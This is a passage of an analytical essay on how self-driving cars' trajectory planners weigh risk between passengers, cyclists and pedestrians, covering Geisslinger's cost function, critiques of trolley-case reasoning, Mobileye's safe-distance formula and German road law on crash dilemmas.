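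The responsibility term discounts the risk to people who helped create the danger. Each person gets a value r, from 0 for no responsibility to just under 1. Combining the first and last terms gives (w_B / n) × the sum of (1 − r)R, so an r of 0.5 halves the weight of a pedestrian's risk in the total. The planner can assign responsibility for breaking a traffic rule, which it detects by working out where each person could legally have gone. It also assigns some to a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead, and a little to everyone in a motor vehicle because of the vehicle's mass. This last rule resembles Kauppinen's argument that a passenger is slightly liable for choosing to travel in a heavy machine. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the values of r open, and accept Kauppinen's point that the software cannot determine people's reasons. The software may also wrongly assign responsibility to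 a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle that the car's sensors cannot detect.

The division by n in the last term corrects the 2022 version, in which Geisslinger and colleagues subtracted the full w_B J_R. They argued that this would stop the planner from ever trying to endanger a responsible person without benefit to others. But with three people and an r of 0.5, the responsible person's risk would enter these two terms with a weight of 1/3 − 1/2, which is negative and would reward the planner for raising that risk. Geisslinger identifies this danger in the dissertation and removes it by dividing by n.

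The equality term can cause a similar problem, which the correction does not fix. Suppose a passenger faces a risk of 0.2 and a cyclist faces none. With weights of 1, the total-risk term is 0.1 and the equality term is 0.2, for a sum of 0.3. Another path leaves the passenger's risk at 0.2 but raises the cyclist's to 0.1. The terms become 0.15 and 0.10, for a sum of 0.25. If the worst possible injury is the same on both paths, the planner takes the second, which raises the cyclist's risk without lowering the passenger's. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. It can happen here whenever the equality weight, w_E, is more than half the total-risk weight, w_B. A designer can avoid it by keeping w_E low, but equality then has less influence where it might be wanted.

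### Scoring the three manoeuvres

The planner can now choose between braking, swerving towards the cyclist and hitting the barrier. The table uses the invented risks from the earlier example, with a weight of 1 for each of the first three terms and no responsibility assigned to anyone. It includes only one risk per person, whereas the software keeps a separate figure for the risk to the car from every other road user.

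| | Brake | Swerve | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-risk term | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| Equality term | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.107 |
| Highest harm | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Cost with γ = 1 | 0.72 | 1.00 | **0.36** |
| Cost with γ = 10 | **0.13** | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Cost with γ = 60 | 0.12 | **0.10** | 0.16 |

With an exponent of 1, the maximin term dominates and the car hits the barrier. At 10, the pedestrian's possible harm of 0.60 shrinks to 0.006, while the cyclist's 0.90 shrinks only to 0.35, so the car brakes. At 60, the cyclist's figure is also just 0.002, so the maximin term has practically no effect and the car swerves, which is the best option under both other terms. The choice changes from the barrier to braking at an exponent of about 6.5, and from braking to the swerve at about 34. Changing this seemingly technical parameter can therefore lead the car to make any of the three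 manoeuvres, and so change who bears most of the danger.

Geisslinger says that the exponent brings the average maximin cost into a range similar to that of the other terms. This is a sensible way to keep one term from dominating the others in everyday driving. But it gives no reason to think that the passenger, the cyclist or the pedestrian should bear the danger in this emergency, and an engineer who set the exponent by looking at averages might never notice its effect in this case.

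With an exponent of 60, the car still swerves even if a responsibility discount makes the pedestrian count for half, because the equality term includes the pedestrian's risk in full. The car would brake only if the pedestrian's r exceeded about 0.62. Under the simple half-weight rule, braking was already the best option.

The scores also depend on all three manoeuvres reaching the cost function. A path into a barrier would presumably fail the collision check. Braking or swerving might not hit anybody, so at worst either would fail the risk threshold. The planner would then discard the path into the barrier before calculating any ethical cost, and the passenger would be spared whatever the exponent. Hölzer would settle such cases even earlier, by making cars brake by default in a crash instead of taking evasive action.

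### Asking people for the weights

The 2022 text does not set the weights either. Geisslinger tried to obtain them from the public in an online survey that avoids several faults of trolley cases. In each of nine questions, respondents chose between two ways of dividing risk between two unnamed people. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and kept the second safe. Option B gave the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so respondents were choosing between a less severe worst injury (A) and a more equal division of risk (B).

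A program then looked for the weights that best fitted each respondent's nine answers. On average, the total-risk principle received a weight of 0.535, maximin 0.347 and equality 0.117. The formula could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of the 247 respondents, compared with about 7% if the answers were random. That is decent evidence that these three principles describe how the respondents chose, but little evidence about the wider public, as most of the respondents were German men in their twenties. The respondents also disagreed considerably, with individual weights for maximin spread across about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger concedes that an average of such views is a compromise rather than a consensus, which would be a setting that everybody could accept.

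Respondents did not choose the exponent. They compared the worst harms directly, as in the question above, which amounts to an exponent of 1. If the planner uses a higher exponent, a weight of 0.347 no longer means what it meant to them. In the three-manoeuvre example, the exponent matters more than the weights, because the planner chooses the barrier with an exponent of 1, braking with 10 and the swerve with 60, whether it uses the survey's weights or equal weights.

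### Two thousand simulated drives

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. The selfish planner minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard planner did not calculate risk at all. Judging by the 100 highest risks that occurred, the ethical planner with equal weights exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one and exposed other road users to clearly less. In the simulated crashes, however, harm to other road users was about the same under both planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attributed to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

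The dissertation repeats the test with the survey's weights and also with each principle alone. The figures below show the total harm from all simulated crashes, with each person's harm measured on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Planner | People in the car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
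| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91, or more than half. Harm to people in the driverless car rose by 0.51, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07 (the third column minus the fourth), about twice as much. Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car, which leaves out the larger increase for people in other vehicles. Those people had not chosen to ride in a driverless car, so the usual argument that its passengers should accept some extra danger does not apply to them.

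The planner that minimised total risk did about as well as the combined planner. It caused slightly less harm to the people in the car, slightly less to other road users as a group, and only 0.08 more to pedestrians and cyclists. Nearly all of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore came from counting everybody's risk, and the equality and maximin terms added almost nothing. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best but led to much more total harm. Maximin alone, though meant to favour whoever is worst off, caused more than three times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the total-risk rule did.

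All of these differences rest on few crashes. One severe collision can add nearly 1 to a total, so a gap of 0.08 is too small to be meaningful, and the fall of 1.91 could come from two or three collisions that occurred under only one of the planners. Many of the scenarios were also built to be dangerous. In a 2023 competition on the same simulation platform, the winning planners solved at most half of the problems. The results can show the direction of a rule's typical effect, but not how many people it would hurt in ordinary traffic.

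The risk threshold had a much larger effect than the fairness terms. Adding an R_max of one in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 and left its division between the groups roughly unchanged. A stricter threshold of one in a million raised the total to 12.73. This can happen because the other vehicles in the simulation follow fixed tracks and do not brake for anyone, so a cautious car that slows down may be hit from behind by a driver who would have stopped in real life.

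For the same reason, neither the 2022 text nor the dissertation tests the responsibility term. When nobody else can react, only the driverless car can prevent a collision, so it makes no sense to ask who else was responsible. Responsibility is the most disputed of the four principles and the only one without results. The claim that discounting reckless people's safety would make them more careful is also untested, and testing it would require people who can learn from what the cars do.

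### Principles that pull in different directions

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the journal that had published the planner. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply.

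The first complaint applies well to the maximin term, because Rawls did not intend maximin for choices in which the probabilities are known. This planner calculates the probability of every collision, but the maximin term ignores it.

The dissertation comes close to answering the second complaint. Geisslinger agrees that the principles conflict and gives that as the reason for combining them. In each of the following cases, applying one principle leads to option A when many people would find B more reasonable.

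| Selects A | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| Maximin | One is certain to suffer harm 0.6, the other 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

The combined formula, which selects the option with the lower score, corrects maximin in the first two cases. With equal weights and an exponent of 1, option B scores 0.90 against 1.75 for A in the first case, and 0.12 against 2.00 in the second. In the third, however, A scores 1.25 and B scores 1.50, so the formula selects A, as maximin does. Raising the exponent doesn't change this, because 1.0 raised to any power is still 1.0, and the survey's weights give the same result. Option A could be defended because it spares both people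 the gravest harm, but then the case no longer shows that maximin needs correcting.

Conflict between principles is not in itself a decisive objection. Most people think that both the amount of harm and its distribution matter, so they will sometimes have to trade one off against the other. A weighted sum at least makes the trade-off explicit, and a critic can recalculate it. But the formula doesn't justify any particular choice of weights, and in the three-manoeuvre example the choice of manoeuvre depends entirely on the weights.

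### Risk from the other driver's side

*Considering Perspectives* raises a different objection, that existing planners calculate risk only from the driverless car's own data. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car estimates a low risk because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout. But the other driver has not seen the car coming and may be in much more danger, or at least feel that way.

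The article overstates when it says that Geisslinger's planner accounts for no such differences, since the planner's harm model already assigns very different figures to a cyclist and a car in the same collision. The planner does leave out how uncertain other people are about what the car will do.

The planner in *Considering Perspectives* estimates two risks for every encounter. One uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the other uses that road user's uncertainty about the car. An "egoistic" setting minimises only the first and an "altruistic" setting only the second, while a "collective" setting minimises the average:

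J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The February 2026 test used 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging lanes and an American highway. The researchers ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two settings, using low, moderate and then high uncertainty about the car.

Under the collective setting, the car's own risk was 7.5 to 8.7% higher than under the egoistic one, and the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3% lower. These percentages are relative to different starting risks, so they do not by themselves prove that the exchange was worthwhile, but the combined risk was also no higher than under the egoistic setting. The altruistic setting did worst, putting the car in considerably more danger without making other people consistently much safer than the collective setting did. This counts against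 the idea of programming a car to ignore its own passengers' safety for the sake of others.

The settings also changed how the car drove. When turning left at a junction, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped and let it pass. When merging, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its movements, and waited for a larger gap if they could not. In the merging scenarios with low uncertainty, it travelled slightly further on average than the egoistic car, so taking other people's view into account did not always make it slower.

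These results share a weakness with Geisslinger's, because the other vehicles follow fixed tracks and cannot brake or make room. This matters more here because the study is about what other drivers expect. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. A car on a real road would have to infer what each driver and cyclist had noticed, and *Considering Perspectives* describes the models that might do this as still at an early stage.

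## Whether engineering can supply ethical rules

Someone has to set the weights, the exponent and the risk threshold in Geisslinger's planner, and many engineers doubt that moral philosophy will help. They think a car that senses and predicts well and keeps a sensible distance will already treat people as it should, and that dilemmas about whom to kill distract from building one. Iagnemma (2018), a former head of the driverless-car company Motional, makes this case for the industry in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*. A driver faces a real trolley case only if they notice an imminent crash in time to consider alternatives, have only one other path, which would also kill someone, and can still steer onto it. Iagnemma calls this combination vanishingly unlikely. Driverless cars should make it even rarer because they are never drunk or distracted and can compare many paths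 at once.

Carmakers have a commercial interest in persuading regulators not to set rules for dilemmas, but several philosophers without that interest have reached a similar view.

### Deciding many times under uncertainty

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that the assumptions behind trolley cases are in tension. A car slow enough to control which person it hits can usually stop, but one going too fast to stop may not have that control. At 30 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and then brakes hard stops within about 9 metres. At 100 km/h it needs about 62 metres, and a sharp swerve at that speed may end in a skid.

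Himmelreich would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a blocked view or turning left across oncoming traffic. Designers must balance safety against mobility, efficiency and environmental impact in all of them. They must also decide ethical questions that involve no unavoidable death, such as whether a passenger who is late for a meeting may pay to override some of the car's safety features.

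Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, starts from the mathematics that driverless cars probably use, a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car never knows the full state of the world. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates that belief whenever new sensor data arrive. Designers attach rewards or penalties to outcomes. Training then looks for a policy, meaning a rule that links beliefs to actions, with the highest expected value of

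r₀ + d·r₁ + d²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and d a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 10% chance of stepping out. If hitting them counts as a loss of 100, keeping speed has an expected loss of 10. Braking hard at once has a loss of 4, from delay and discomfort. The car could also slow slightly, for a loss of 1, and check again. If the pedestrian does step out, the car then brakes hard (4), with a remaining 5% chance of a collision (0.05 × 100 = 5). The expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × (4 + 5) = 1.9, so slowing slightly is the best of the three options. A trolley case leaves out this option because it allows only one decision and the chooser has nothing more to learn.

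Roff also doubts that anyone could train a car on trolley cases. Learning systems need many examples and many mistakes. One research team let a drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to fly, and nobody will do that with cars and pedestrians. Simulation avoids harming people, but someone must still mark each outcome as good or bad first, and Roff writes that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

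This is a strong argument against treating a solved trolley case as a piece of software, and against expecting the mathematics to produce an ethic by itself. In the pedestrian example, the car keeps its speed if designers set the penalty for a collision below about 15, and they cannot learn from sensor data that this is too low. Roff accepts this, and says the real moral choices lie in the rewards and in the method for trading one objective against another.

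### Putting a price on risk

Noah Goodall, who drew attention to the ethics of crashes in 2014, proposed in 2016 that designers borrow from risk management. The software would add up the risks and benefits of each action and compare the totals. A Google patent applies this to a car waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the next lane would give the car a view of the light, at a small risk of hitting something in its blind spot. After a crash, investigators could trace the calculation. The method also always produces a recommendation, whereas strict rules may conflict.

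Governments already publish some of the figures this requires. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended a value of $9.4 million for each death prevented and $13.30 for each hour of travel time saved. These figures would be enough to decide the earlier case of the car behind a cyclist. Waiting 15 seconds costs one passenger about 5.5 cents. If a severity of 1 means death, waiting instead of passing close removes a risk of 1.7 deaths per million encounters, which is worth about $16. The car should therefore wait, even with twenty people held up behind it.

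So engineers can sometimes take a weight from an existing policy instead of inventing one. But the policy is itself a judgement about how much safety is worth, and the government made it for choosing between road improvements. Adding everything up in dollars also hides that the passenger saves time while the cyclist bears most of the risk. Goodall recommends asking whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it and had any say in it, questions he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Neither has a numerical answer that a planner could look up.

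### Tests of common sense

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas et al., 2020) argues that the dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi, Smith et al., 2021) proposes testing a driverless car's common sense directly instead. When a person passes a driving test, we presume that they have enough common sense to handle situations the test didn't cover. The paper argues that we should probably not presume this of a driverless car.

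*Driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, calls for cars to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. An engineer can measure how smoothly a car brakes and check whether it behaves alike in similar situations, but reasonableness is harder to test. The paper describes a car's priorities as a hierarchy, perhaps with safety first, road rules second and the flow of traffic third, but adds that the car must be able to determine when to depart from a rule and by how much. This flexibility is necessary because a car that always put safety first would never drive. Providing it requires the same trade-offs that the planner's weights express.

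A test also needs a pass mark. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method for picking a fairly small set of test cases from a large database of human driving. The set includes everyday situations as well as rare and dangerous ones, and the researchers compare the car's performance with what people did. This is an advance, since nobody can test every situation. Human performance is a convenient benchmark, but it isn't obviously the correct one, because people can drive badly.

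Other engineers train cars to imitate human drivers, hoping the cars will learn the courtesies that keep traffic moving, such as letting someone merge. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, object that this approach lacks an ethical framework. They want designers to aim for phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which in a driver means judging particular situations well from experience. The objection is sound, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain tailgating as well as courtesy, and someone must decide which the car should copy.

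### What trolley cases are still good for

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) argues that trolley cases are relevant even if no driverless car will ever meet one. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law accurately describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Trolley cases could likewise isolate a morally relevant property, such as the difference between killing someone and letting them die, that also matters in messier cases.

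In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. Most of us would surely let the car brake. If so, minimising harm cannot be the only thing that matters. Keeling directs this at an early version of *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, which called avoiding harm the "main safety goal" of any driver. That is a little unfair, because a main goal need not be the only one. But the example does count against letting a planner minimise total harm without limit.

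Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard theory of choice under risk, which weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. On this theory, someone must decide what makes an outcome better or worse before probabilities are applied, and trolley cases help with that decision. The reply succeeds if moral importance works like expected utility, but someone who thinks that a small risk to a bystander is permissible, although certain harm is not, may deny that it does. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that philosophers still disagree about the value of comparing autonomous vehicle accidents to trolley cases.

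The analogy with gases also has a weakness. A physicist can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but we cannot check whether an intuition about deaths that are certain still holds when the risk is one in ten million. And a case can show that a property is relevant without showing how much weight it should get. Keeling concludes that programs that take trolley cases as input, such as Leben's, fail as instructions for a car, because the car will not know how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive. He sensibly argues only that the cases should help car designers work out what matters.

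Although Goodall emphasises risk, he keeps trolley cases for a similar purpose. He treats them as edge cases, the extreme inputs that software testers use to check a program. For example, the choice between hitting a motorcyclist with a helmet and hitting one without exposes a problem that a designer who told a car to maximise safety might otherwise miss. Testing with such cases makes sense even if they never occur, and I see no good engineering objection to it.

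### The statistical trolley dilemma

The rarity of trolley cases matters less when we count journeys by the million. Take an invented example in which driverless cars pass between a truck on the left and a small car on the right a billion times. If they keep to the middle of the lane, 50 of their passengers and 30 people in the small cars are seriously injured. If they keep 20 centimetres further from the truck, the numbers are 30 and 40. Nearly everyone gets home safely, and no car ever selects a person to injure. But whoever sets the lane position decides whether 20 fewer passengers and 10 more people in the small cars are seriously injured.

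In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) call this a statistical trolley dilemma. Bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some large vehicles, are a precedent from before driverless cars. Gibea and Uszkai recount that the European Union regulated them to move some risk from pedestrians to the people inside the vehicles. The regulators could do this without imagining a particular pedestrian facing certain death, but they needed the view that pedestrians, being more vulnerable, had the better claim to protection.

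This answers Iagnemma's point about rarity, but it does not restore the classic trolley case as a guide. Someone who would divert the trolley to save five people may still object to shifting danger from passengers, who chose to ride in the car, to strangers who did not. Judging the lane example also requires knowing how 20 centimetres changes each group's risk, which only engineers can find out. Goodall describes a version that designers could easily miss. A car might leave a longer gap behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a crash, mostly heavy ones. A larger share of its remaining crashes would then involve small, cheap cars, and so perhaps poorer people, although nobody intended this.

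### A following distance with a proof

The most ambitious attempt to derive good behaviour from engineering is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes it as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. The paper assumes that society will expect driverless cars to cause a thousandth as many deaths per hour as human drivers. Confirming this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, more than a hundred times what Waymo had driven by June 2026, and the miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

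They instead turn the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into formulas. Five rules guide the work:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Give right of way instead of taking it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

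d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers a bad case in which the front car brakes at b_f while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds, and then brakes at b_r or harder until it stops.

Two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in about 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or 25.7 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it needs only 21.3 metres to stop, and the safe distance falls to 15.0 metres.

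| Input | Where the number comes from | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both speeds | Sensors | How much measurement error to allow for |
| Response time | Tests of the car | How rare a slower response must be |
| Rear car's acceleration | A limit in its own software | How briskly it may drive |
| Rear car's braking | Tests of brakes and tyres, which set a maximum | How hard it should be ready to brake, given its passengers and the traffic behind |
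| Front car's braking | An assumption, since the rear car cannot measure it | How violent a stop it must be prepared for |

These judgements affect both road capacity and safety. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane moving at this speed carries about 1,790 cars an hour at the longer distance and 2,770 at the shorter one. If the rear car braked at 4 m/s² and had to allow for the front car stopping dead, the distance would be 39.8 metres. But if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the 8 allowed for, a rear car 25.7 metres behind could hit it at about 17 km/h in the worst case the model permits.

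Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters express what drivers may assume about one another, and say that regulators should set them. They also require a good interpretation of the duty of care to be useful, meaning that it must not make cars so cautious that they block traffic. This requirement is sensible, but it accepts some danger in exchange for mobility.

Under the model's assumptions, a car that keeps the safe distance, and brakes as required when the distance becomes unsafe, will provably never run into the car ahead. The proof goes step by step through time and shows that each dangerous moment ends in either a safe distance or a complete stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for motion along the lane in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The theorem holds whether the rear car brakes at 4 or at 6, so it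 gives no reason to prefer either figure.

The model also involves a moral choice. It is meant to ensure that a driverless car never causes an accident, which is different from minimising injuries. In the earlier emergency, swerving towards the cyclist had the lowest total risk. The fifth rule does not require that swerve if it would cause another accident, and the aim of never causing one counts against it. This is close to Foot's view that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help. The model is also supposed to distinguish assertive from aggressive driving, but *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls even that line "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

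### Braking by default

Engineers have more authority when they show that a car cannot follow a proposed rule. Hölzer makes this case in his review of Paulo and Kirchmair's book, which argues that the public should decide whom cars save. He adds an engineer, Technico, to the book's two fictional professors and has him ask what a real system could do with their recommendations.

The preference for saving the larger group is among the strongest that surveys have found, but a car cannot always tell how many people are in front of it, since one pedestrian may hide another. It also cannot foresee how everyone nearby will react when it swerves. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle that its sensors missed. Hölzer also warns against assuming that a car that drives well in one environment will drive well everywhere. He thinks Paulo and Kirchmair rely too much on the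 industry's promises when they imagine cars that know the traffic along their whole route.

He concludes that cars should brake in a crash unless they can justify doing something else. He cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking, causes no other collision, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably. In the three-manoeuvre example, swerving had a total risk of 0.11 and braking 0.13, so unpredicted hazards would need to add only a little over 0.02 to the risk of swerving to make braking safer.

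Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends nearly the same rule by appealing to how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. Lawlor argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others, even if it would be right to divert the trolley in the standard case. The two positions agree about today's cars but could differ about future ones. Hölzer defends braking until cars can manage the uncertainties, so better sensors and predictions would weaken his case. They would not weaken Lawlor's, because a perfectly predicted swerve can still impose a risk on someone else.

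Braking by default is also a rule for distributing harm, because it leaves the remaining danger with whoever is in the lane, including a child who has run out after a ball. Hölzer partly defends this by saying that such emergencies would mostly result from unlawful behaviour, and that it seems wrong to make law-abiding people bear the harm. This claim about responsibility is awkward to apply to the child, and the technical argument for braking is better without it.

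### The premises engineering has to borrow

Some of the ethical premises are so modest that they are easy to overlook. If a car cannot count the people ahead, nobody should require it to save the larger group, but that conclusion depends on the premise that rules should not demand the impossible. Hardly anyone will dispute this premise, so findings about what a car cannot sense, predict or control can rule out a proposal almost by themselves, though only while those limits last.

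Findings about trade-offs do not settle ethical questions so easily. According to the lane-position figures, a 20-centimetre shift would spare 20 passengers and injure 10 other people. To recommend the shift, an engineer also has to assume that injuries prevented in one group can offset injuries caused in another. An engineer who rejects it might hold that passengers should bear the risks of their own journey. Both are moral claims compatible with every measurement. Similarly, someone has to choose a standard of care before the following-distance formula can convert it into metres.

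Engineering can still change which moral questions we ask. Besides the trouble sensors have with children, Hölzer notes that training data may underrepresent some groups. He wants policymakers to decide how much of this unequal treatment to accept when designers can reduce it but not remove it. Trolley cases would not have raised that question because everyone in them is perfectly visible.

It is less clear who should supply the missing premises. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that the trade-offs in a car's software are political, not moral. On their view, a driver in an emergency asks "what shall I do?", while a community regulating its cars asks "what shall we do?", and a good answer serves the community's own ultimate ends. This fits following distances rather well, since the right gap depends on what everyone else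 on the road is doing. But a community in which most people drive might rank short journeys above the safety of the few who cycle, and a planner could serve that ranking perfectly. The cyclists' complaint would be hard to state without appealing to morality. They could still make it, because Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow people to judge political decisions from a moral point of view.

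## What law and official codes require of cars

Engineers who need a moral premise could take it from the law. For more than a century, parliaments and courts have been deciding how much danger people may impose on one another on the road, and their decisions bind even those who disagree. A carmaker that follows the law doesn't have to claim its own moral authority.

Some laws set only how safe a car must be overall, while others determine who is exposed to the remaining danger. Germany has gone furthest in making laws of the second kind.

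### The German ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked fourteen people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop, to write ethical guidelines for driverless cars. As the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), they produced twenty rules. Under these rules, governments should license driverless cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. In an emergency, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew of exceptions, such as a collision with a road tanker that causes an oil spill, but preferred a rule that engineers could apply and that would work in most cases.

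Rule 9 covers choices between people. It prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age or sex. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but states that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries, since a car that steers into one person to spare three is both offsetting victims and reducing injuries. The commission answers by distinguishing decisions made in an emergency from those programmed in advance. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because doing so would use innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others. Those passengers are identifiable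 when the minister gives the order, but nobody knows whom a car will hit when a programmer writes its software. A program that minimises casualties may therefore be in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

The commission adds the condition that the program must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Taken literally, this is stricter than the argument requires. Suppose passengers and cyclists each face 10 units of risk. One program cuts the risk to 8 for both groups, and another cuts it to 5 for passengers and 7 for cyclists. The second program fails the condition, even though everybody is safer under it than under the first. But if the condition were only that everybody gains, a program that cut passengers' risk to 1 and cyclists' to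 9.9 would also pass, and cyclists could reasonably object to that.

The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It is undecided only about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the car can affect how many of them die. Minimising deaths in those cases "would appear reasonable", but the members could not agree and asked for more research. This resembles Hübner and White's view that a car may minimise harm among people already involved in a crash, and both leave it unclear whether a cyclist in the next lane is involved.

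### What German law adopted

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not provide for "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (translation in Kirchmair, 2023, *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*).

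Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims and did not require cars to save the greater number either, so the Act does not settle whether a car may hit one person to save three. In its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government (Bundesregierung) argued that a law could not settle individual dilemmas in advance without leaving gaps. It therefore offered programmers only a general framework, which has to respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars think the guarantee of dignity forbids offsetting anyway.

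A 2022 regulation added a rule that when a car must endanger either its occupants or people outside, it must not give lower priority to protecting the people outside. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's cars would put their occupants first. A 2022 European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar rule and also bans weighting people by personal characteristics.

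Germany's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) requires the car to assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s², a figure engineers would otherwise have to choose. In the earlier following-distance example, which assumed 8 m/s² for the car in front, this would lengthen the safe distance from 25.7 to 28.5 metres.

These rules still do not settle whether a car should brake for the pedestrian, swerve towards the cyclist or hit the barrier. They exclude a planner that avoids the barrier because it counts only the passenger's safety, and one that gives the pedestrian less weight for being old. But they permit three policies that lead to different choices: minimising total risk (the swerve), avoiding the most severe possible injury (the barrier) and refusing to endanger the cyclist (braking). All three treat passengers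 and outsiders alike and ignore personal characteristics. The rules might even allow a planner to give the pedestrian half weight for crossing unlawfully, because the bill's examples of personal characteristics are age, sex, and physical or mental constitution, and conduct is not obviously such a characteristic.

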